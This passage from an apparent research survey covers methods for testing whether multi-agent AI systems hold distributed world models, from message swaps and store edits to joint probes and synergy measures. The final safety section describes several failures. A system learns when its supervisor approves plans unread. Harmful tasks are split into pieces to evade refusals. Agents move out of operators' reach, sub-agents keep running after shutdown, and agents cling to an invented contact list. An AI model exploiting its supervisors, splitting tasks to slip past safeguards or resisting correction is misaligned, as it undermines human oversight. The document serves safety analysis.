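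In a second task, each agent had one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiver answered correctly 72.6 per cent of the time with no message, 80.8 per cent with the right messages and 46.8 per cent with messages from another question. The researchers had trained the message channel separately for each task, so these results show what such a channel can carry but not that modules would develop one on their own.

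The timing of messages also affected the results. A single exchange just before the answer raised the science score to 87.8 per cent, but the code score was only 10.8 per cent because the agent with the table needed the request earlier. An investigator who swaps a message after the receiver has used it will see no effect and may wrongly conclude that the message is unimportant.

Simply removing messages can also hide what they do. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, compared LatentMAS with no message, the right message and a message from another question. On school mathematics problems, adding the right message changed a small model's accuracy by −1.00 percentage points, which they split into two parts:

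−1.00 = −6.17 (the effect of a message from another question) + 5.17 (the effect of the right content)

The message's content improved the receiver's performance, but receiving any message lowered it by slightly more. In another test, the receiver wrote a message to itself with the same amount of computation. This worked about as well as the sender's message, so the test gave no evidence that a separate sender was necessary.

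Text messages allow further controls. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) starts from 959 frozen points in the runs of agent teams. At each one, it delivers the coordinator's message unchanged, masks it, replaces it with neutral text of the same length, puts another sender's name on it, or withholds it until the receiver has committed to an action. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses seven conditions, including one that attributes an agent's own words to its partner. Changing only the sender's name can reveal whether the receiver treats some modules as more trustworthy than others, which would be part of a self-model.

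### Editing the stores

If the orchestrator reads the latest switch reports from a store, the investigator can edit one and check several later decisions. Suppose both switches are up and the investigator changes the south record to "down". The comparing design should now send the vehicle by the longer road. If its other decisions use the same model, it should also quote the customer a later arrival time and hold back loads too heavy for that road, even though the record contains neither arrival times nor loads. A system with only a rule linking the switches to the route would change the route but not the other decisions.

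Repeating the edit with the north switch down should have the opposite effect on all three decisions, because the switches now match. In the camera design, neither edit should change anything.

Deleting the south record is a different test, because it leaves the chance that the bridge is passable at 50 per cent. If the system keeps choosing correctly, it must be getting the information from somewhere else.

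In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited the stores of four agent systems, including one with several agents. The stores held full records of earlier tasks, summaries of the lessons learned, or both. The researchers emptied the records, shuffled their steps or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They also corrupted the summaries or replaced them with meaningless characters.

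Damaging the full records usually reduced success substantially, while damaging the summaries mostly made little difference. In a system that stored only summaries, removing them reduced success on all four kinds of web task, but replacing their text with meaningless characters had little effect. Having a block of text seems to have helped more than its content did. An inspector who found an accurate summary of a supervisor's habits in a store would therefore need to check whether the system used it.

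Zhao and colleagues measured task success, which doesn't show whether an edit changed related decisions consistently. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reviews an experiment that shows why this matters. Agents played a repeated game that tempts each player to exploit a cooperative partner. When researchers replaced most of an 80-round history with invented cooperative rounds, one model's rate of cooperation rose from 6.9 to 97.4 per cent. The model may have used the history to predict its partner, or it may just have continued the pattern. Testing it on decisions about the partner that the history didn't cover would help to tell which.

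The same review describes a test that changed a shared workspace but not the software of the coding agents using it. The agents fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when researchers reset the program to a correct state before each one, but 36.5 per cent when the agents worked on the program as earlier repairs had left it.

External stores are easier to edit cleanly than a module's weights. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), no current method can delete one complete memory from a language model without changing related knowledge. But if the module also has the fact in its weights, editing the store may not change the answer. An evaluator might credit a correct answer to the right record when it came from the weights, an irrelevant memory or overlapping words (*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

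### Replacing a module

Modules that have worked together for months may depend on undocumented conventions. For example, the south reader and the orchestrator may have learned their own code for "up" and "down". To test for this, the investigator replaces the south reader with one of equal skill that hasn't worked with the other modules. If the orchestrator can't interpret the new reader's signals, the comparing design's correct choices should fall from 100 to about 50 per cent, then recover as the two learn a new code. The north-only and camera designs should be unaffected, but so should a comparing design that uses a fixed message format. A system that performs just as well after the replacement may therefore still have a distributed model.

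*TeamTR* (2026) describes a team of three language models that had trained together. When researchers replaced the smallest with a larger model, the team's score on competition mathematics immediately fell by 18 per cent, then gradually recovered. The larger model was probably more capable, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the drop. However, the drop may only reflect mismatched formats, because the new model needed adjusting to the team's protocol.

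Some systems keep written records of their modules' shared history. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes a memory of "who knows what", with a profile of each agent's strengths and past collaborations. After a module is replaced, the orchestrator may keep assigning work according to the old module's profile. The investigator should therefore do the replacement twice, once with the stored records intact and once with them erased.

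Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, made a very similar comparison. Language models played 56 small games with invented words and hidden rules, so they couldn't know the rules from training. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In the others, a fresh agent played each round with a full record of the earlier rounds or with a note of at most 300 characters from its predecessor. On the ten games where one model, gpt-6.1-sol, lost most from passing notes, its average scores out of 5 in the last four rounds were:

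| What each agent received | Score |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note written from the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every round | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did no harm as long as the record was kept. Some rules took several rounds to work out, so the evidence for them was spread across records that were uninformative on their own. A new agent could combine those records. When each agent instead passed notes to the next, it left out observations that it had no way of knowing were important, and the evidence was lost.

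Measuring only accuracy can miss the effects of shared history. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) gave two of six agents useful evidence and the other four distractions. Remembering earlier questions changed whom the agents consulted but did not detectably improve their answers.

### A proposed procedure for agents

Upreti and colleagues propose a standard set of changes for testing language-model agents. An evaluator runs a task, changes one thing, runs it again and converts the difference in behaviour into a score from 0 to 1. The changes target five abilities:

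- **Context:** Edit the request. Relevant edits should change what the agent does, and irrelevant ones should not.
- **Memory:** Insert facts that later inputs contradict, or lengthen the gap between a fact and its use.
- **Tools:** Remove tools and check whether the full set does better than the best single one.
- **Planning:** Put different kinds of error into tool results and check whether the agent changes its plan to suit.
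- **Self-monitoring:** Vary the difficulty, include unsolvable tasks and ask the agent to predict its own success.

The tool test is the closest to a test for distributed world models, because it compares the whole system with its best part. The memory test could show whether separate stores stay consistent. Upreti and colleagues leave building the benchmark to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the scores predict failures in use. They expect two agents with equal success rates to get different profiles and fail in different ways.

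### Tracing causes through a long run

The investigator first has to decide what to change in a run of several hundred steps. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that methods for explaining single predictions are poorly suited to such runs, in which small early errors can spread through later steps.

A language model can read the log and try to name the step that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) found that this worked better than guessing. Models identified the responsible agent best when they saw the whole log at once, and the responsible step best when they read it in stages. But a reader of the log can mistake something that happened at the same time for the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that investigators should freeze the run, change only the suspected cause and let the system continue.

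*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step in a failed run, re-executes everything after it, and counts the step as responsible for the failure if any of several replacements leads to success. This method may pick out the wrong step, because a clever replacement could repair an earlier mistake. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead has the agent take the step again many times and measures how the distribution of results shifts. So far, its validation uses artificial examples with known causes.

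A restored run may differ from the original if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined the failures. Once the researchers restored that position, every copy matched the original.

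In the dispatch system, a missing detail like this could make a vehicle break down after an edit even though it hadn't in the original run, and the investigator might blame the edit. Restoring the run once with no edit and comparing it with the original would expose the problem. Comparing only the outcomes may miss it, as in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, where the final scores were always identical.

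### What can mislead

Redundancy can hide the importance of a part. If the camera design had two cameras, removing either one alone would change nothing, even though the system needs one of them. Removing parts in groups solves this, but the number of groups grows quickly with the number of parts. Ten parts make 45 pairs and 1,023 possible groups.

*Causal Agent Replay* offers the Shapley value, which is the amount a part adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the parts could join. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes it as a way to detect both redundancy and synergy, but the value alone doesn't distinguish them. In the comparing design, the first report to join adds nothing and the second adds 50 points, so each report gets 25. With two cameras, the first to join adds 50 points and the second adds nothing, so each camera also gets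 25. To distinguish the two cases, the investigator has to check how much the score falls when one part is removed from the complete system. It falls by 50 points in the comparing design and doesn't change with two cameras.

Changes can also produce inputs unlike any the system receives in normal use. If the orchestrator crashes when the south report is missing, the crash is not evidence that it was using the report's content. On medical questions that the receiver could answer alone, Cheng and colleagues found that blanking the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, while replacing it with a cache from a different question lowered the score by only 0.4. *LatBridge* (2026) reduces this risk by taking replacement messages from similar tasks and matching their length and numerical scale. The dispatch investigator should likewise update the time on a swapped report, or the orchestrator may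 reject it as out of date.

Some models also appear only after the system has run for a long time. The dispatch log gives useful estimates only once it covers enough trips. In Liu's experiment, gpt-6.1-sol lost 0.03 points by passing notes in games that a single agent could solve within two rounds, but 1.01 points in games that a single agent took more than four rounds to solve or never solved. A test that ended after two rounds would have missed most of the difference. Upreti and colleagues accept that their procedure misses gradual drift and recommend also observing agents in use. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring trends because collective abilities may grow without a clear point at which they appear.

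### What a negative result licenses

If the investigator swaps the north report 20 times and the route never changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This assumes that the trials are independent and represent normal use. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a change. Zhang and Emu likewise note, about their smaller effects, that a range of uncertainty that includes zero doesn't show that an effect is negligible.

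A convincing negative result also needs evidence that the test could have detected an effect. On standard mathematics and science questions, Cheng and colleagues found that swapping caches changed the accuracy of three models by less than 2.8 points, the gain that LatentMAS's designers had reported. They could interpret this with some confidence because the same kind of swap had a very large effect when the receiver needed the sender's list. The channel worked, but the receiver could answer the standard questions without it, so the result doesn't show that the modules can't pass facts to each other.

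For the dispatch system, an adequate negative result would support a claim such as "with these stores and modules, the north report changes fewer than 1 per cent of route choices". It would not show that the system has no model of the bridge, because the camera design passes every swap and has a complete model of it. A system may also have a model that it isn't using, like the inert maps in some language models. A negative result for routes would not be evidence about other subjects either. The investigator would have to edit the approvals table, the roster and the file log, then see whether the system submits its plans at different times, to find out whether it has a model of its supervisor.

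## Measuring what the modules encode jointly

Editing a system's messages and stores reveals only the models that the system uses. An investigator who can record the modules' internal states can also train a probe to look for a model that is present but unused. Finding a distributed model requires a *joint probe*, which receives the states of all the modules at once.

### Training a joint probe

To test whether the dispatch system as a whole encodes the bridge's condition, the investigator records several thousand runs. In each run, a program saves the state of every module, message and store at one moment and joins the numbers into one list. The investigator labels each list according to whether the bridge was actually passable, then trains one small function to predict the label from the list and scores it on runs left out of the training.

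A high score for the joint probe has several possible explanations, so the investigator trains the same kind of probe on other data for comparison. If a probe on one module's state scores as high, as it would in the camera design, that module has the whole world model and the model is not distributed. If a probe on the system's raw inputs scores as high, the system may only be storing its inputs.

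The investigator also trains a probe on shuffled labels, giving each list the label of another run chosen at random. Joint states are long, and with 5,000 numbers per run but only 1,000 runs, a linear probe can usually fit any set of training labels perfectly. On the left-out runs, a probe trained on shuffled labels should be right about half the time. The joint probe's result counts as evidence only if its accuracy on those runs is clearly higher.

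A linear probe cannot read the bridge's state from the two switch positions, and a short calculation shows why. Write N and S for the positions, with 1 for up and 0 for down. A linear probe calculates aN + bS + c and predicts "passable" if the result is positive. To be right every time, it needs

c > 0 (both down)

a + b + c > 0 (both up)

a + c < 0 (only north up)

b + c < 0 (only south up)

Adding the first two lines gives a + b + 2c > 0, and adding the last two gives a + b + 2c < 0, so no choice of a, b and c works. The best linear probe gets three of the four cases right. Least squares, a common way of fitting such a probe, gives a = b = 0 and predicts 1/2 in all four cases.

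A two-layer probe scores 100 per cent. Its first layer can calculate max(0, N − S) and max(0, S − N), and its second layer can subtract both from 1, which gives 1 when the switches match and 0 when they differ. But the probe would also score 100 per cent on the north-only design, which never compares the reports. Since the states contained two switch positions and the probe compared them, the model of the bridge may be in the probe.

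The two-layer result still shows that a very simple combiner could get the bridge's state from the joint state, which matters in a safety inspection. The linear probe is more useful for finding out whether the system itself does the combining. An orchestrator that compares the reports briefly stores "match" or "no match". A linear probe applied to a recording from that moment scores 100 per cent, which it never does on the north-only design. But at that moment the orchestrator's state alone is enough to give the bridge's state, so the model is no longer distributed. The investigator should record each run at several moments to reduce the chance of missing the comparison.

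### Control tasks

Researchers who trained probes on language networks also had difficulty telling how much of a high score was due to the probe. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a remedy. Its probes used the internal states of a network called ELMo to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, it also trained probes on a *control task*, in which each distinct word was given a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The network had no way of encoding these tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

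| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe beat the linear one by a tenth of a point on the real task, tagging parts of speech, and by more than 20 points on the arbitrary task. Its small advantage on the real task could easily come from its own capacity.

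Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which part of a system looks more informative. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, and a probe can often guess the part of speech from that identity. A store full of customers' names could give a joint probe a similar shortcut.

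A control task for the bridge would assign "passable" or "blocked" at random to each of the four combinations of switch positions. There are 16 possible assignments. The two-layer probe can learn all of them, so its selectivity is zero. A linear probe can learn 14 perfectly, but gets at most 75 per cent on the other two, which are the real rule and its opposite. Its average over all 16 is 96.9 per cent, so its selectivity on the real rule is about −22 percentage points. Neither selectivity figure is evidence that the system itself represents the bridge.

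Shuffling the labels detects probes that fit noise, but it would not have shown that the two-layer probe could have learned almost any rule. Shuffling moves labels at random between runs, so the same switch positions occur with both labels and the probe's accuracy falls to 50 per cent. Its 100 per cent on the real labels then looks impressive. A control task can detect that a probe is this flexible.

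*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, which made it seem the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the states. The message is longer when the probe has to learn much of the task itself.

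Selectivity remains a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still recommends it. Researchers now also design controls to test for specific shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers insert them into another run. Early states recover it more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed this control. In the dispatch system, the equivalent would be to shuffle the bridge's labels only among runs from the same hour, in case the bridge is usually open in the morning.

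### The mapping dilemma

A more powerful probe can find encodings that a linear one misses, but it brings back the problem that an unrestricted function can match any network to any algorithm. The assumptions behind the proof by Sutter and colleagues suggest that joint states are especially vulnerable to this. The most important assumption is that no layer loses information about the network's input, which lets an unrestricted function recover the input from the state and compute the algorithm's steps itself. A joint state that includes a log of every input meets this condition by design. The proof also assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task and has enough neurons to match the algorithm's steps.

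In the team's experiments, the score depended heavily on the power of the matching function. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name Juana as the recipient. A model with 410 million parameters began to succeed after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer matching function scored almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training, even before it began, while a linear function's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

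Nobody has a principled way to decide how powerful the function should be, a problem Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards the linear result in this experiment but admit that they can't justify the intuition formally.

They also found that the powerful function failed when the test sentences contained only names absent from the training sentences, apparently because it had learned something about particular names. An investigator can check a joint probe in the same way by leaving a whole category of runs, such as every run in one month, out of training and testing the probe on those runs. This guards against memorising but not against a probe that combines the modules' information itself, since a two-layer probe that compares two switches works in any month.

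### Synergy without a named fact

A probe can find only what the investigator has chosen to look for. Information decomposition can detect that modules carry information jointly before anyone knows what the information is about. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) develops tests of this kind for groups of agents by measuring how well a group's present state predicts its future.

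In the test of *emergence capacity*, Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the present states of two agents, and X′ᵢ and X′ⱼ are their next states. The information that the present pair gives about the next pair splits in the same way as the information about the bridge:

I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; X′ᵢ, X′ⱼ) = redundant + unique to i + unique to j + synergy

Riedl calculates the synergy for every pair of agents and takes the median.

The *practical criterion* uses a group signal V, a single number calculated from all the agents' states. With V′ for its next value,

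score = I(V; V′) − Σₖ I(Xₖ; V′).

The first term measures how well the signal predicts its own next value, and the sum adds up how well each agent alone predicts that value. Suppose the bridge operator often moves both switches at random but always together, so the bridge stays as it was. Let the signal V be whether the switches match, and suppose they match on half of all days. V's present value predicts its next one perfectly, while neither switch alone predicts it at all, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

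Riedl also measures I₃, the information that three agents' states together give about V′, and G₃, the amount by which I₃ exceeds the information from the best pair among the three. A positive G₃ means that no pair gives as much information about V′ as all three agents together.

All these amounts tend to come out too high by chance when the record is short, so Riedl repeats the calculation on shuffled copies of the data. One method swaps states between agents within each round, which keeps the group's total but destroys any consistent roles. Another moves short blocks of rounds to different times, which breaks patterns that last longer than a block. The corrected score is the score on the original data minus the median score on the shuffled copies.

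### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl applied the tests to a guessing game played by ten copies of GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and a program adds the ten guesses and tells all the agents whether the total is above or below a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate or see each other's guesses, and they are not told how many others are playing.

The game is hard for agents that all think alike. Suppose the target is 163 and every agent repeatedly guesses the middle of the remaining range. They all say 25, then 12, 18, 15, 16 and 17. The last two guesses total 160 and 170, and the group can then only alternate between those totals. It can succeed if seven agents say 16 and three say 17, but that requires agents to respond differently to the same feedback.

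Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint. The persona prompt added an invented character for each agent, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and told the agents to consider what others might guess and adjust to complement them. In the table, p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

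| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Corrected group-signal score | Positive (p < 0.001) | Positive (p < 0.001) | Positive (p = 0.02) |
| Information from three agents about the next group error (I₃) | None detected | None detected | Positive (p < 0.001) |
| Extra information from the third agent (G₃) | Slight (p = 0.026) | About zero | About zero |

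The agents also developed more distinct and lasting habits when they had personas, especially when they had to think about others. The guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error only in that third condition, where the best pair predicted it about as well. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better.

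The evidence for synergy is weaker than the smallest p-values suggest. Only about 3.5 per cent of groups individually passed the group-signal test at the 5 per cent level, no more than expected by chance, so the overall result depends on combining many weak individual results. The pairwise result depends on how the data are analysed. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and removed simple time trends, the plain and persona groups passed and the third condition failed. With a stricter correction, based on simulated agents that always guess the midpoint, only the third condition passed.

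Even at face value, the results show coordination but not a world model. Riedl's tests relate the agents' guesses to later guesses and errors. The only fact outside the group for the agents to model is the target, and Riedl subtracts an equal share of it from every guess before the analysis. This makes games with different targets comparable, but it also removes most of the information the guesses might contain about the target.

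The summing also happens outside the agents. The game's program adds the guesses and compares the total with the target, so the program is the combiner and contains both numbers explicitly. The agents only respond to the word it returns.

A joint probe would better test whether the guesses encode the target. When a group has just succeeded, its guesses sum exactly to the target. A single guess of 16 suggests only that the target is near 160, so most of the information is redundant and the group jointly supplies the last digit. Here again, the probe itself would do the addition.

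The experiment also doesn't show that agents with no model of others can coordinate. Each agent is a language model, and some of their written reasoning is explicitly about the other players. One expected clever companions to "flank me with 8 and 10". Groups of Llama 3.1 8B solved 5.5 to 14 per cent of games, compared with 51 to 75 per cent for three much larger models. Riedl attributes the difference partly to the smaller model's weaker reasoning about others.

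### Synergy inside a language model

The same methods can show how information is divided within one module. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) treated a language model's *attention heads* as its parts. Each layer has several heads, which control how much the processing of one token draws on earlier tokens. In one model they instead used experts, which are subnetworks that are active for only some tokens.

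They gave open-weight models six kinds of prompt, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue, and recorded the activity of every attention head over 100 tokens of the response. They then measured synergy and redundancy for each pair of heads, using a method closely related to Riedl's pairwise test. Synergy was concentrated in the middle layers, and redundancy in the early and late ones. In Pythia-1B, whose developers published snapshots from its training, this pattern was absent at first and formed gradually.

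To test whether the synergistic heads mattered, the team switched heads off progressively, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the model's predictions for each next token with those of the intact model. The predictions changed more than when the team switched heads off in random order. In another test, the team added random noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads. Accuracy on competition mathematics problems fell more than when the team added noise to randomly chosen heads, and it fell least when the noise was in the most redundant heads.

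The team trained a small mathematics model with reinforcement learning, updating only half of its heads. Accuracy improved most when they updated the more synergistic half. But with ordinary training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

These experiments are good evidence that these heads are important, but they don't show what information the heads share. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reduced each head's output vector to its magnitude. The outputs (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have magnitude 5, so a head could switch from encoding "passable" to encoding "blocked" without changing the measurement. The random comparison heads also came from throughout the network. Comparing heads within the same layer would better show whether synergy matters or only a head's position in the middle of the network.

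### Where the measurements break down

A full decomposition has 4 separate amounts for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and 7,828,352 for six. Riedl and Rosas call the calculation intractable from six sources upwards, and most modular systems have more stores and modules than that. Both sets of experiments measured pairs and averaged the results, which misses any fact that needs three sources, such as whether an odd number of three switches are up.

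The amount of synergy also depends on the definition of redundancy. Suppose a drawbridge works only if both of its motors do, and each motor independently works half the time. The states of the two motors together provide 0.81 bits of information about whether the drawbridge works, and each state alone provides 0.31 bits. If redundancy is defined as the smaller of the two individual amounts, it is 0.31 bits, neither motor provides unique information, and the synergy is 0.50 bits.

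Riedl and Rosas describe another definition, under which synergy is the most that a message could reveal about the drawbridge without revealing anything about either motor on its own. The best such message is whether the motors are in the same condition. If they differ, the drawbridge is certainly out of action. If they are the same, it is equally likely to work or not. The synergy is then 0.81 − (½ × 0 + ½ × 1) = 0.31 bits. Some properties that researchers want from a definition contradict each other, so no definition can satisfy everyone.

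Small samples inflate estimates of shared information. Suppose three agents' guesses, each recorded only as high or low, are unrelated to a two-valued group signal. After ten rounds, an estimate calculated directly from the observed frequencies will still average about half a bit, because ten rounds are too few to sample the eight possible combinations of guesses adequately. Part of Riedl's analysis uses only the first ten rounds, so it needs the corrections and shuffled baselines.

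Redundancy can mask synergy in the group-signal test. Suppose ten modules all record whether it is raining, and two of them also read one of the bridge's switches each. The group signal is the weather together with the state of the bridge. Each is equally likely to take either of its two values, and neither changes from one step to the next. The signal's current value gives 2 bits of information about its next value. Each of the ten modules gives 1 bit, about the weather, so the score is 2 − 10 = −8 bits. The group has 1 bit of synergy about the bridge, but the test subtracts the weather bit ten times, so a negative score is inconclusive.

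Many investigators also cannot get the data. Riedl used GPT-4.1 through its developer's interface, which returns text but not hidden states, so the analysis covers only the agents' guesses. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used models with published weights. For a system built on closed models, an outside investigator can include messages and stores in a joint probe, but only the developer can add the models' hidden states.

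### The case for measuring synergy anyway

Riedl and Rosas accept most of these limits and still recommend the method. They argue that researchers often describe a team of agents as more than the sum of its parts, and that without a shared criterion nobody can compare such claims or properly dispute them. Simpler measures can fail to distinguish modules that repeat each other from modules that complement each other. Riedl and Rosas would keep those measures and use decomposition to clarify what each one captures, even when the full calculation is infeasible.

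Riedl and Rosas also show that an investigator can sometimes establish synergy by ruling out other explanations. They use a study of people answering questions with an AI's help. On questions that the AI could not solve alone, it had almost no information about the answer, so neither redundancy nor information unique to the AI could explain why people improved. They attribute most of the remaining improvement to synergy, using the term broadly enough to include anything that people already knew but could produce only after talking to the AI.

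The same reasoning gives limits for two modules without settling on a definition, provided that none of the four amounts can be negative. Redundancy is then at least zero and at most the smaller of the two individual amounts. From the equations for the bridge, it follows that

I(B; N, S) − I(B; N) − I(B; S) ≤ synergy ≤ I(B; N, S) − max(I(B; N), I(B; S)).

For the drawbridge, the synergy must be between 0.19 and 0.50 bits, and both rival answers fall in that range. For the two fair switches, the limits coincide at 1 bit, so the choice of definition makes no difference. The upper limit is the joint information minus the information in the best single module. Investigators make the same comparison in terms of accuracy when they compare a joint probe with the best single-module probe. If they have already trained the probes, they can estimate both limits from the same recordings.

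## What a distributed model means for safety and design

A system isn't necessarily dangerous just because joint probes and message swaps both indicate that it has a distributed model of its supervisor. A public library contains enough psychology to manipulate most people, but people don't consider it a threat. The danger depends on how much of the model can reach a combiner when the system makes a decision, and on what the combiner does with it. Both factors differ considerably between planning, manipulation and evading correction.

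### Planning

To make a long-range plan, a system needs a way to rank distant outcomes, information about where each action leads, and a working record of the options it has compared. The information about actions can stay spread across modules, because the combiner can fetch it piece by piece.

Suppose an orchestrator wants the best route of up to ten moves through 20 junctions, with three roads out of each. From any starting point there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of moves, but the orchestrator need not try them all. It can work backwards from the destination and calculate, for each other junction s with t moves left,

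V(s, t) = max over roads a of Σ P(s′ given s, a) × V(s′, t − 1),

where V is the best achievable chance of arriving. This takes at most 10 × 20 × 3 = 600 evaluations, and every value of P can come from a different store. A routine of a few lines is therefore enough to plan over a map that no module contains.

Such a routine works only on a problem that someone has already laid out, with named junctions and roads. A global plan draws on facts that nobody listed in advance, so the combiner also has to work out which facts matter and where to find them. A language model with a search tool can do that, but a route solver can't. This danger depends more on the combiner's abilities than on the amount of scattered knowledge.

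### Manipulation

A system can need very little information to take advantage of a person. In the example of the approvals table, the staff roster and the file log, the system needs only the fact that the supervisor usually approves plans unread on Fridays. A query that joins the tables is enough to derive it. Limiting channel capacity would not help much, because three bits are enough to specify a weekday.

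Persuasion is more demanding. To write a false safety report that this supervisor would believe, a system needs a general grasp of what people find plausible, which the three tables don't provide. A language model has that grasp, and the tables make it more dangerous by adding details about the supervisor.

Dividing up a task can also defeat the modules' own safeguards. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, cite an experiment by Kothamasu and colleagues in which language models refused 88.3 to 96.4 per cent of harmful tasks when given them whole. When the researchers split the same tasks into harmless-looking pieces and used a separate session for each, the refusal rate fell to between 5.5 and 16.6 per cent. The researchers combined the results themselves, which an orchestrator that divides up work does routinely.

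### Evading correction

Scattered information can also be enough to weaken operators' control over a system. In the example of the four files, a short query and an ordinary reliability rule were enough to move a switch reader out of its operators' reach.

Correction can also fail when no model of the system exists anywhere. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, explains that when operators terminate an agent that has launched others, the sub-agents carry on working if the stop signal doesn't reach them. The remedies are to pass every shutdown down the chain and to give each agent a time limit, and neither depends on what the agents know.

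A false belief in a shared store can have a similar effect. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which language-model agents share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for it while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Reid and colleagues attribute the agents' persistence to their saved memories and the shared files.

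Even if engineers kept self-models out of a system, much of this danger would therefore remain. They would still have to test whether the whole system stops when told to and whether corrections reach every store.

### General ability in a patchwork of agents

Tomašev and colleagues take the worry about combination furthest. Their *patchwork hypothesis* is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents that individually fall short of it. Their argument is largely economic. The most capable models cost too much for most jobs, so firms buy cheaper specialized models and use software to send each job to the most suitable one. Shared protocols let agents find and use one another's tools.

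The change could be gradual, or it could happen suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. On HiddenBench, a simple controller made groups much more accurate, which is a small-scale example of a sudden change. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not recognise the change, because no individual agent would have to look different. Some of the parts might be human, if the network set the objectives and hired people for narrow tasks.

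One premise of the hypothesis, that single models are limited, has weakened. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could manage software tasks of less than three hours, but by November 2026 the evaluator METR was reporting up to 27 hours for public models. As single models become more general, general ability is less likely to appear first in a group of limited ones. The safety concern remains, because more capable agents can also combine.

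Formal results support the narrower claim that safe agents can be unsafe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents a system by rules of the form "these abilities together make that one available". If a forbidden ability requires two others and two agents have one each, neither agent can reach it alone, but the pair can. Franco and Gershenson prove a similar result for agents that run programs and exchange messages. They also cite McCullough's earlier result in computer security that connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one.

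Each of these proofs needs only one example, like the bridge, so they don't show how often the problem arises. Experiments give some idea. Franco and Gershenson cite work by Jones and colleagues in which a combination of language models produced vulnerable code in 43 per cent of trials, compared with 3 per cent for the models on their own.

### Drexler's case for separate services

Drexler argues that people can control a system of services more easily than a single opaque agent, even if the system knows a great deal. Developers can test each service separately and have independent systems criticise one another's proposals. If training penalises computing use, a service will also tend to lose any machinery it doesn't need for its task, which Drexler argues would leave well-optimised components no spare capacity to plan for world domination.

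Separation also lets overseers see where a system gets its abilities. A component trained with access to an efficient outside service gains little from developing the same ability internally, so it has to call the service, and a monitor can record the call. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, and a call to one for synthesising neurotoxins could trigger a warning.

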